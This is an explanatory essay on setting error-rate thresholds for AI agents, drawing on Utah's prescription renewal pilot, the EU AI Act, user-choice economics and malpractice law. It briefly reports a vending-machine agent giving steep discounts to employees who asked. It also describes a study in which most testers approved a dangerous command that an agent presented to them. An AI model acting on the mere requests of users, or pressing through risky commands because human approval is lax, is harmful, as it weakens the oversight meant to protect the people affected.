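# Setting competence thresholds for AI agents: lessons from malpractice law, licensing exams and locum supervision

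## What is a competence threshold for an AI agent?

A competence threshold for an AI agent is the level of performance, in tests or on real cases, that the agent must reach before it may do a given job with a given amount of human checking. AI agents are AI systems that take actions for a user, such as sending a prescription or buying something, rather than only answering questions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that agents pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight. A threshold is needed because, if nobody checks each step, somebody has to decide beforehand how often the agent may be wrong.

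One such agent renews prescriptions in Utah, where the health technology company Doctronic runs it under an agreement with the state. Doctronic is the deployer, meaning the company that puts the agent to work on real cases. A patient who already takes a blood pressure tablet, for example, can ask the agent for another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. The terms on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bar the agent from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled or addictive substances, or changing a treatment plan. The agent can approve a request, refuse it or escalate it to a physician, and any of these can be a mistake.

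A wrong approval renews a drug that the patient should no longer take. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes how this could happen when the agent has only a record of what pharmacies have dispensed. Recent blood tests may show that the patient's kidneys, which clear some blood pressure drugs from the body, no longer work well. Or a hospital may have stopped the drug at discharge while the old prescription still looks active in the pharmacy's data. The dispensing record does not reliably show either fact, and the patient may not mention it.

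A wrong refusal can harm a patient by leaving them without a medicine they need, even though refusing seems cautious. The memorandum cites an estimate linking patients' failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. That estimate covers missed medication in general, not the effect of refusals, but it is a good reason not to treat refusal as harmless.

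An agent can also err by failing to hand over a case. Some patients on Doctronic's list take apixaban or clopidogrel, which hinder clotting and so raise the risk of bleeding. The Utah office proposed that the agent ask these patients about unusual bruising, blood in the urine and similar signs before each refill, and send the case to a physician if they answer yes to any question. An agent that renews the prescription after a yes has made an error even if the patient turns out to be fine, because a physician should have made the decision. The opposite error, handing over cases that don't need a physician, mostly wastes time, but an agent that escalated every request would be useless even though it would never wrongly approve or refuse one.

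### What a bare error rate leaves out

An error rate is the share of cases an agent gets wrong. Suppose a company reports a 2% error rate for its prescription renewal agent, and that 980 of every 1,000 requests are safe to renew and 20 are not. An agent that approves every request has a 2% error rate and stops none of the dangerous renewals. An agent that stops all 20 but also refuses 20 patients who should have had their medicine has the same error rate, so you can't tell them apart from the reported figure.

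Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same problem in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* with a real skin cancer app advertised as having "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. They recommend looking separately at recall, the share of real melanomas that the system finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are genuine.

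An agent's error rate also depends on the mix of cases it handles. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of simple requests and on 11% of requests from patients who take many drugs at once. If nine in ten requests are simple, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. In a clinic where only half the requests are simple, the same agent's error rate is 6%. This is why Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues insist that test cases resemble the people the system will be used on. If the test includes few patients from some group, the overall score can be excellent even though nobody knows how well the system works for that group.

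A competence threshold also needs a clearly defined task, including what counts as one case. An agent that buys things online may have to get ten steps right to complete a purchase. If it has a 2% chance of failing at each step, and the failures are independent, it fails to complete 1 − 0.98¹⁰ of its purchases, or about 18%. Reporting a 2% error rate without saying that it applies to steps would therefore be very misleading about purchases.

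None of these figures measures severity. Twenty errors might be twenty refills that arrive a day late, or nineteen late refills and one haemorrhage. The obvious remedy is to count serious errors, meaning those that could cause lasting or costly harm, separately from minor ones. Another option is to give each kind of error a weight and combine them into a single score. If a wrong approval weighs 50 times as much as a wrong refusal, the agent that approves everything in the example above scores 20 × 50 = 1,000 and the overcautious one scores 20, so the score can rank them. But somebody has to choose the 50, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even assuming such a number exists is a moral position, since it implies that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health system. Separate counts also require a moral judgement when somebody sets a limit for each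 count, but that judgement is easier to see.

Lastly, someone has to decide which cases were errors. When Utah announced the pilot, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's statement that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. This is an agreement rate, the share of an agent's decisions that a human reviewer agrees with, and agreement does not prove that the decisions were correct. A physician who sees only the pharmacy record that the agent saw will also miss the failing kidneys and agree with the agent's mistake. The figure also concerns treatment plans, whereas the agent in Utah decides on renewals.

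The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report approvals and refusals separately, with the physicians' agreement rate for each. Doctronic has also graded its disagreements with physicians by medical risk. With reports like these, a reader could tell the two imaginary agents apart.

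A threshold for this job might specify that the task is renewing prescriptions for listed drugs, that the test patients resemble those the service sees, and that the judges are physicians with the full medical record. It would also set limits on how many serious errors and how many minor errors the agent may make in 10,000 requests. Until the agent shows it can stay within those limits, a physician checks each decision before it takes effect (review before release). Once it has, the physician may check decisions after they take effect (review after release). Choosing the limits is the hard part, and there is no publicly agreed failure rate to copy.

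### Three instruments from the professions

Professions faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. Doctors, lawyers and pharmacists make mistakes, some of them serious, but society lets them work under certain conditions.

In malpractice law, the standard of care is the care, skill and knowledge that the law expects of a competent professional in the same circumstances. A court applies it when an injured patient or client sues, and judges the professional's conduct in that case. A surgeon with an excellent record can fall below the standard in one operation, and a patient can die even though a mediocre surgeon met it. The standard therefore contains no error rate, but it helps determine which bad outcomes count as errors. People have to settle that before they can measure an error rate.

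Licensing exams test people before they practise. Candidates answer questions or deal with simulated cases, and the examining body sets a pass mark. Those who qualify receive a licence with a scope of practice, meaning the tasks, patients or clients they may take on. Unlike a court, an exam produces a number, but that number describes performance on the examiners' cases. How well it predicts performance in practice depends on how closely those cases resemble the actual work.

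Supervision limits harm while the work is being done. It matters most for trainees and for locums, professionals who fill a post temporarily, often in an unfamiliar workplace. A locum may be fully qualified and still not know where the hospital keeps its allergy records. Under staged supervision, a senior colleague checks every case at first, then fewer as the newcomer builds a record of good performance. The newcomer makes the same mistakes as they would unsupervised, but the colleague corrects some of them before they reach the patient. The share of mistakes that the colleague notices and corrects is called the catch rate.

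### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets a performance requirement for high-risk AI systems but no numerical threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must design these systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers must also declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use, so deployers will get a figure from the provider.

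The omission is deliberate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that EU product law states the result a product must achieve and leaves the technical detail to standards, and that "accuracy" in Article 15 is a broad term for how well a system does the task its maker designed it for. A melanoma detector and a program that sorts job applications must each be accurate enough for their own purpose.

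The requirement does not bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

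It also will not cover every agent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of high-risk uses, including robot-assisted surgery, CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the provider's intended use, and a general-purpose agent may have no single intended use. Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider clearly rules out high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the materials pointed to such uses.

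Even for agents that fall under Article 15, Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that accuracy is the right requirement, because it presupposes a correct answer. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no single allocation is clearly correct. Consistency does not solve the problem, because in practice assessors measure it as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time, so it has the same flaws as those measures. An agent can also reach the right result by means that nobody wanted, and would still score as successful on a metric based only on results.

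This objection is strongest where competent people would disagree about the answer. It is much weaker for prescription renewal, where the decision to keep supplying a blood thinner to a patient who reports bleeding hardly depends on local priorities. Another of their points, that agents' competence is uneven in ways that are hard to predict, applies to both jobs. When the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock sensibly, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A good average on tested tasks is therefore weak evidence of competence on an untested one.

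Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness fits agents better, since it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions and needs no fixed answer. But they object that the Act treats robustness narrowly, as a matter of technical faults, backups and fail-safes. They also find it worrying that the Act's performance duties for deployers amount to little more than keeping logs and monitoring, although deployers decide which tools an agent can use and what it is allowed to do.

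Technical standards were meant to fill in the detail, but a general standard covers AI in every sector. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) argues that no such standard can set a performance threshold that makes sense in all of them. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be intolerable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, similarly says that standards may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and should mainly require providers to show that the ones they chose are appropriate.

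The argument rules out a single numerical threshold for all jobs, but not one for a particular job. Bisconti and Galisai want such thresholds set in sector profiles that supplement the general standards. A profile for clinical triage, for instance, could require a minimum sensitivity (the share of ill patients the tool flags) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag) for a stated range of illness prevalence.

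Progress on the general layer has been slow. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards for the Act, on quality management. Work on a separate accuracy standard began on 4 August 2026, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* project page of DIN, the German standards institute. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry describes that document as "not specific to any particular sector", so the finished version is unlikely to specify how many wrong renewals a clinic can accept.

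## Does users' acceptance of mistakes show what error rate is acceptable?

Neither the AI Act nor its standards set an error limit for a particular job, so one could let users decide. If people keep paying for an agent that is wrong in 5% of cases, perhaps 5% is acceptable. Economists call this method revealed preference, because it infers what people value from what they choose.

### The case for letting users decide

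Users know things about their own situation that a regulator doesn't. Someone who asks an agent to book a restaurant knows whether a wrong date would ruin an important dinner or just mean another phone call. A single error limit for all bookings would be too loose for some customers and too strict for others.

A more serious argument is that, for some people, the alternative to a cheap, imperfect service may be no service at all. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports a poll of 1,343 US adults, about a third of whom had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 19% said the cost of seeing a professional was a major reason, compared with 32% of those earning under $40,000 a year. Among those who had asked about physical health, 42% did not follow up with a professional, and the figure for mental health was 58%.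 In a survey of more than 5,500 US adults by West Health and Gallup in late 2025, 14% of recent AI health users said they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit and 16% said they couldn't reach a provider. If a strict error limit forced a company to put a physician on every case, the price might rise beyond what these people can afford.

The access argument covers only some users, though. Gallup found that most users combine AI with ordinary care, for example by reading up before an appointment. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. Some of the people who never followed up presumably didn't need to. All these surveys concern chatbots that give information, and an agent that acts on a wrong answer gives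 the user less chance to catch the mistake.

### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose a professional charges $100 and errs in 1% of cases, while an AI agent charges $4, as Doctronic does for a renewal, and errs in 5%. Each error costs the user $500 and other people $3,000.

| | Professional | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $4 |
| Expected cost of errors to the user | 1% × $500 = $5 | 5% × $500 = $25 |
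| **Total for the user** | **$105** | **$29** |
| Expected cost of errors to other people | 1% × $3,000 = $30 | 5% × $3,000 = $150 |
| **Total for everyone** | **$135** | **$179** |

A user who considers only their own costs saves $76 by picking the agent, but the professional is $44 cheaper when we count everyone's costs. The user isn't careless or irrational, and may know both error rates exactly.

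With the same numbers, the user prefers the agent until its error rate passes about 20%, because 4 + 500 × 0.202 = 105. If everyone's costs are counted, the agent is worth using only below about 3.7%, because 4 + 3,500 × 0.037 is roughly 135. A limit based on what this user accepts would therefore be more than five times too high.

If the user can't afford the professional, we have to compare the agent with going without help. Suppose going without costs the user $200 and costs nobody else anything. Then the agent is the better option, because its total cost is $179, including the harm to other people. But if going without costs only $100, the agent makes things worse overall, and the user will still want it because their share of the $179 is only $29. So the access argument can justify a higher error rate than the professional's, but only where going without is worse overall than using the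 agent.

An agent's mistakes can affect people other than its user, and who they are depends on the job. When a coding agent writes an insecure login page, much of the harm falls on the customers whose data leaks. If a wrong prescription renewal puts a patient in hospital, an insurer or a public health system may pay most of the bill. Colleagues may have to redo the work. In an April 2026 Founder Reports survey of US workers, 45% said they had fixed or redone a coworker's work that relied too heavily on AI. This is weak evidence because it comes from a publisher's own online survey and doesn't show how often the same workers redo work that involved no AI.

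### Why users may not notice errors

Even if all the harm from mistakes fell on users, their acceptance would be informative only if they could recognise the mistakes. With many expert services, they can't. A patient whose symptoms go away doesn't know whether the treatment was right, and a car owner can't tell whether the old part needed replacing. Economists call such services credence goods, because buyers have to take the quality on trust.

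In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants couldn't distinguish AI answers to medical questions from doctors' answers, and they rated the AI's low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that lay people were more willing to act on an AI model's advice about traffic, planning and property law than on advice from UK lawyers. Both experiments used models that are now old, and today's answers are probably more accurate, but the problem is readers' ability to judge the answers, which better models don't improve.

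Users may also discover errors long after they have formed an opinion of the service, or never discover them. If an agent makes an error in 5% of uses, about 60% of people who use it ten times will have had no error (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If users ever notice only one error in five, about 90% will have seen none (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Nearly all of them would honestly report that the agent works well.

This makes satisfaction figures hard to interpret. Only 5% of the chatbot health users in Pew's survey said the information was not too helpful or not at all helpful, but people may well find a wrong answer helpful if they don't know it is wrong. Confidence figures are also hard to interpret. In a May 2026 poll of 2,480 US adults by KFF (2026), 69% of those who used AI for health information at least monthly were confident that they could tell whether what it told them was true, against 51% of those who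 used it occasionally or never. The poll didn't test whether they could. Regular use may teach people to spot errors, or confident people may use AI more.

When users can't judge accuracy, they may go by what they can see, such as speed and polish. In KFF's earlier poll, 65% of those who had asked a chatbot about health said a major reason was to get quick or immediate information or support, more than gave any other major reason. As for polish, Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covered 9,830 conversations with Claude, of which 1,209 produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code. In those 1,209, users gave more detailed instructions than in other conversations, but the share who checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower and the share who pointed out missing context was 5.2 points lower. These differences are small, and Anthropic couldn't observe whether users tested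 the code or showed the document to a colleague.

### How often people check

Surveys suggest that people want accuracy, particularly at work. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports a September 2024 survey of 170 people. In it, 67% said that accuracy was very or extremely important in the AI tools they used at work, and 33% said so for their personal lives. The questionnaire didn't define accuracy, and it measured opinions rather than behavior.

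Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) summarises a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted from November 2024 to January 2025. 66% said they relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Only 46% of all respondents were willing to trust AI. People can therefore depend on a system they say they don't trust, so continued use alone doesn't prove that they find its error rate acceptable.

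Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) has more recent figures from 1,106 employed US adults. They used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, including only 6% with no changes at all, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. The 66% figure doesn't measure how many outputs went unchecked, because someone who reads a good draft carefully may also change very little.

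Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That could be sensible, since most commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people would notice a dangerous command. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in a low number because it was arguing for an automated check to replace these requests, and testers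 working on somebody else's project had less to lose than developers working on their own. Even so, 13.6% is so low that it would be hard to treat a user's approval as evidence that a command was safe. Reviewers whose job is to check an agent's decisions might do better.

Showing users more of an agent's work doesn't necessarily help them catch its mistakes. In the first of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewed a list of the agent's steps and missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

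### What people give up for speed or price

In experiments, researchers can tell participants the error rate, which removes some of their ignorance, and then observe what they choose. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the ten attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The bidding rules made it in their interest to bid what the chance was worth to them.

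Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, so people responded to errors, but weakly. Their bids fell by $0.06 in total, whereas the expected value of a chance to win $0.50 falls by $0.20, from $0.45 to $0.25, when the probability of winning drops from 90% to 50%. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have expected a different success rate from the one they had watched. Still, it suggests that an acceptable error rate derived from what people will pay could be far off, even when they have just seen the failures.

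Where the stakes are higher, people seem much less willing to accept AI in return for speed. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025), 802 Australians chose between hypothetical screening programmes. In Australia, two radiologists currently read each mammogram, and results take about 14 days. Respondents would accept AI in place of one radiologist if results came 10 days faster. They would want results 21 days faster to accept an AI that decided which scans the specialists would see, and about 39 days faster to accept AI alone. Even instant results would save only about 14 days, which is not enough for either of these last two options.

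People disagree more than these averages suggest. Pearce and colleagues found that 40% of respondents cared most about accuracy and had no strong views on how the programme used AI, while 42% were strongly against AI. A threshold based on the average would suit neither group. This disagreement is a reason to let individuals choose, where a service can offer more than one option.

Prices from such experiments also need careful interpretation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 of these studies and found that effectiveness was most often the feature people ranked highest. Yet the amounts people would pay for a 1% gain in diagnostic accuracy ranged from $0.08 to $0.26. If that gain means one more correct diagnosis in a hundred, someone who would pay at most $0.26 for it values avoiding a wrong diagnosis at $26. Few people would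 give that figure if asked directly, so it's a poor basis for an error limit.

### When people reject an algorithm

Users can also be too strict. Besanson and Todeschini describe a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people who saw an algorithm make even small errors abandoned it for human forecasters who performed worse. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion.

Some people avoid AI without having seen any errors. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment in which Longoni and colleagues offered people a free stress diagnosis. 40% signed up when a human would make the diagnosis, compared with 26% when a computer would, although both groups received the same information about accuracy. The paper also cites an experiment by Chen and Cui in which 1,762 American adults read descriptions of physicians. Participants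 trusted a physician less, and were less inclined to seek care, if the description mentioned AI assistance.

If user acceptance were the test, results like these would bar an agent that makes fewer mistakes than the person it replaces. They are consistent with the evidence that people overlook errors, because someone can judge an algorithm harshly for a mistake they see and still approve a dangerous command they didn't read. In both cases the reaction depends much more on what the user notices and who did the work than on how often the work is wrong.

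### What users can sign away

The law limits how far a deployer can rely on users' acceptance of risk in its terms of service when the service is important. The leading American case is the California Supreme Court's *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963). To be admitted to a charitable research hospital, Hugo Tunkl had to sign a form releasing it from liability for its employees' negligence, provided that it had chosen them with due care. He later sued over his treatment. A jury found the release binding, but the Supreme Court held it invalid because the agreement affected the public interest.

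The court listed six signs of such an agreement, and a contract need only show some of them:

- The business is of a kind that people generally think suitable for public regulation.
- The service is of great importance to the public, and often a practical necessity.
- The provider offers it to anyone who qualifies.
- The provider has a decisive advantage in bargaining.
- The provider uses a standard form and gives customers no option of paying a reasonable extra fee for protection against negligence.
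- The customer or their property comes under the provider's control and is exposed to its carelessness.

The hospital's contract had all six. By the same reasoning, a waiver in the terms of an agent that renews heart medication would be hard to enforce, since the service is regulated, often necessary and sold on a standard form. A waiver for an agent that books restaurants would be much more likely to hold up in court.

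*Tunkl* also bears on whether cheap services are allowed to be careless. The hospital argued that the release should bind at least its charity patients, because they paid nothing. The court held that a hospital owes paying and non-paying patients the same duty of care, partly because a patient who can't pay has the least choice and is least able to bear the loss. But an injured patient still has to prove negligence, and the court said the hospital would not have to guarantee recovery. A company may therefore sell a service that sometimes fails, but where the public interest is involved, it can't escape responsibility for failures that proper care would have prevented.

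Defenders of user choice can accept all this and still argue that informed adults should be free to buy a cheaper service. A company could charge $4 for renewals by an agent alone and $30 for renewals checked by a physician. The court itself wrote that "no public policy opposes private, voluntary transactions" in which someone takes on a risk in return for something. Offering the physician's check at a reasonable price would also remove one of the court's six objections, although the others could remain.

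I can't find a good objection to this argument when the errors are minor, affect the person who chose the tier, and are noticed in time to correct them.

A customer whose agent twice books a restaurant for the wrong date can switch to the more expensive tier or to another company. For serious errors, though, customers can make an informed choice only if they know each tier's serious error rate. They can't check this themselves, so someone other than the seller should measure it. Customers who can't afford $30 for the more expensive tier don't really have a choice between tiers.

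Experiments suggest that both information and liability affect how well markets for expert services work. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), buyers had either a large or a small problem and couldn't tell which. A seller could provide a cheap treatment that fixed only small problems and charge for the expensive one. Without liability, human buyers were less likely to approach AI sellers than human ones. The market worked better when sellers were liable, meaning that they had to solve the buyer's problem. In another version, human sellers could hand their decisions to an AI model and choose its objective, such as maximising their own profit or the total benefit to both sides. When buyers could see the chosen objective, the market did very well even without liability. Erlei notes that outside the laboratory, some regulation may be necessary before buyers can believe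 such a disclosure.

Disclosure to the user does not address the $3,000 that each error costs other people in the earlier example, because those people never agreed to anything. Liability could address it by making both the professional and the deployer compensate them. If both passed the expected cost on to customers, the professional's price would rise from $100 to $130 and the agent's from $4 to $154. Adding the user's own expected losses brings the totals to $135 and $179, so the user would now choose the professional without anyone setting an error limit. But the deployer would have to pay for every error, and malpractice law makes professionals pay only for negligent ones.

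## What does malpractice law require, and can it be turned into an error rate?

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. A patient who sues has to show four things: that the professional owed them a duty of care, that the professional breached it by falling below the standard of care, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury is one a court will compensate. Because the case is civil, the patient only has to show that each of these is more likely than not.

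Suppose a physician renews a patient's blood pressure tablets without opening last week's blood test results, which show that the patient's kidneys are failing. The physician's duty to the patient is rarely in dispute. According to Hall's *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery*, a doctor takes on that duty by starting to care for the patient. The physician breached it if a competent physician would have opened the results. If the patient would have fallen ill anyway, the breach did not cause the illness, and if the patient stays well, there is no injury to compensate. The same careless act can therefore lead to large damages or none.

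### How English courts fix the standard

The leading English case concerned electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current through the brain to set off a seizure. John Bolam's doctor gave him no muscle relaxant and did not have staff hold him down, and the seizure broke his hips. The experts disagreed at the trial in February 1957. MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors, reports in *A responsible body of medical men* that one psychiatrist called the lack of restraint "foolhardy", while others thought Bolam's doctor had acted properly. Many doctors believed that holding a patient down made fractures more likely.

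Mr Justice McNair told the jury to deal with this disagreement by applying the standard of "the ordinary skilled man exercising or professing to have that special ...", as quoted in MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*. A doctor is not negligent if he followed a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men". The jury found for the hospital.

A responsible body need not be a majority. If nine hospitals in ten had used relaxants, a doctor at the tenth could still have met the standard, as long as competent colleagues defended what he did. So a poll of doctors would not settle a Bolam case.

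A profession could excuse bad practice by finding a few respectable members to defend it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, addressed this risk in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing trouble. A doctor failed to come when a nurse called her, and Patrick suffered brain damage after his breathing failed and his heart stopped. The hospital admitted that the doctor should have come. Only a tube in his windpipe would have saved him, and she testified that she would not have inserted one even if she had come. The experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have done so.

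Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge may find a doctor negligent even when experts support the doctor, if their opinion is not "reasonable or responsible" (quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*). The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a view with a logical basis. He expected judges to reject expert opinion very rarely. He did not reject it in this case, so Patrick's family lost.

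### Custom in American courts

American courts traditionally judged doctors against custom, meaning what doctors usually do. For most other occupations, custom is only evidence, and a jury can decide that everybody in the trade was careless. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) gives the two usual reasons for treating doctors differently: lay jurors can't easily judge medical decisions, and courts trusted doctors to put their patients' safety ahead of profit.

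The classic statement of the ordinary rule is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a shipping case decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. Two tugs had each lost a coal barge in a storm. Neither carried a radio receiver, which could have brought a weather warning in time to reach shelter. Only one line of coastal carriers supplied radios, so the owner could say it had followed custom. Judge Learned Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the available technology, and that courts must decide in the end what care requires. The court held the owner liable because radios were cheap and reasonably reliable.

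The Supreme Court of Washington applied similar reasoning to medicine in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma, a disease in which pressure in the eye damages the optic nerve. Her ophthalmologists had not measured the pressure until she was 32, because the profession did not routinely test patients under 40. An expert testified that glaucoma affected no more than about one in 25,000 people under 40, compared with 2 or 3% of people over 40. The court accepted that the doctors had followed the profession's standard but still held them negligent, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless, and would have shown the disease.

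Few courts have followed *Helling*. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) quotes a commentary by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, that calls the case "anomalous". But custom has become less decisive in other ways. Peters found that by 2000 roughly 40% of states had begun judging care by what a reasonable physician would do instead of what physicians usually do. Even in states that officially follow custom, judges often let experts testify that care was "acceptable" without discussing how common it was.

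One reason is that custom is hard to prove, because experts often have no way of knowing what share of doctors would have done the same thing. Customary care can also be poor. Peters cites a finding that, fifteen years after a major study showed the benefits of strict glucose control, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests. A court that measured competence by that custom would have to excuse doctors who gave fewer tests than recommended. Anyone who sets an error limit by copying current practice likewise risks accepting poor performance.

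### The 2024 restatement

In May 2024 the American Law Institute approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice (*Torts: Medical Malpractice Is Approved*, 2024). Restatements organise the rules that judges have developed. They don't bind courts, but many courts rely on them. Section 5 of the new restatement requires a provider to exercise the level of care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent" by its peers in similar circumstances.

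The "regarded as competent" test is a compromise. Custom is still often good evidence of competence, but a jury may now find that a common practice is obsolete. Jurors can't invent their own medical standards, because the patient normally needs an expert to testify that other providers would not regard the care as competent. Peters, who advised the drafters, would have preferred a plain "reasonable physician" test but thinks the two tests would work in much the same way.

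epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025), a summary for clinicians, notes that a physician with below-median skill can still meet the standard. If the law required median skill, nearly half of all doctors would fall short, no matter how good they all were.

The circumstances also matter. According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog, the restatement lists the patient's condition, the medical knowledge and treatments available at the time, the provider's resources, differences between groups of providers, and what the provider told the patient or the public about its skill, experience or scope of practice. A rural clinic without a scanner isn't negligent for failing to scan, for example, and a court may hold a clinic to the specialist expertise it advertises.

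Under the restatement, a doctor who followed a guideline from an authoritative body can offer that as evidence of competent care, and a jury may accept it as sufficient. But a patient can't prove negligence merely by showing that the doctor departed from a guideline, since the doctor may have had a good reason. An error rate therefore shouldn't count every departure from a checklist as an error.

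States may adopt the new definition slowly or not at all. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), an article whose abstract the American Law Institute reproduces, predicts that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. A US Supreme Court dissent quoted the definition in March 2026, according to The ALI Adviser's *Chiles v. Salazar*, but the case was about free speech, not malpractice.

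### Being wrong without being negligent

All of these tests judge what the professional did, given what they knew or should have known at the time. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, doctors thought a patient probably had tuberculosis but feared Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They performed an exploratory operation, which damaged a nerve. She had tuberculosis, so she had not needed the operation. In the House of Lords, Lord Scarman held that this outcome did not prove negligence if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the decision to operate as proper at the time.

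The Harvard Medical Practice Study shows how many injuries fall on each side of this line. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) analysed 30,121 randomly chosen records of patients hospitalised in New York in 1984. Nurses and records analysts screened the records, and two physicians independently reviewed those with signs of trouble. The physicians looked for adverse events, meaning injuries that were caused by treatment rather than disease and that prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. For each adverse event, they judged whether negligence was to blame.

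Adverse events occurred in 3.7% of hospital stays, and negligence caused 27.6% of those events, so about 1.0% of all stays involved a negligent injury. The statewide estimate for the year was 98,609 adverse events, 27,179 of them involving negligence.

In their example, a patient takes a drug for the first time and has an allergic reaction. This is an adverse event without negligence if the drug was appropriate and nobody could have known about the allergy, but it would normally count as negligence if the allergy was already known.

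An avoidable mistake is not always negligent. A companion paper, *The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients* (Leape, Brennan and colleagues, 1991), reports that reviewers found errors in the management of 58% of adverse events but judged only 28% negligent. So in roughly 30% of adverse events, someone made a mistake that the reviewers did not think fell below the standard. Before judging negligence, the reviewers considered how complex and urgent the case was, how much doctors agreed about the right treatment, and how serious the consequences could have been.

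Outcomes also depend on the patients. Brennan and colleagues found adverse events in 16.1% of vascular surgery stays and 1.5% of obstetric ones, but no significant difference between specialties in the share of those events caused by negligence. They concluded that differences in how often specialists get sued do not reflect differences in competence. That goes a little too far, because a similar share of many more adverse events means more negligent injuries per patient. By their estimates, about 2.9% of vascular surgery patients (16.1% × 18.0%) and 0.6% of obstetric patients (1.5% × 38.3%) suffered negligent injuries. The figures do show that a single limit on bad outcomes for all specialties would mostly penalise doctors who take on dangerous operations.

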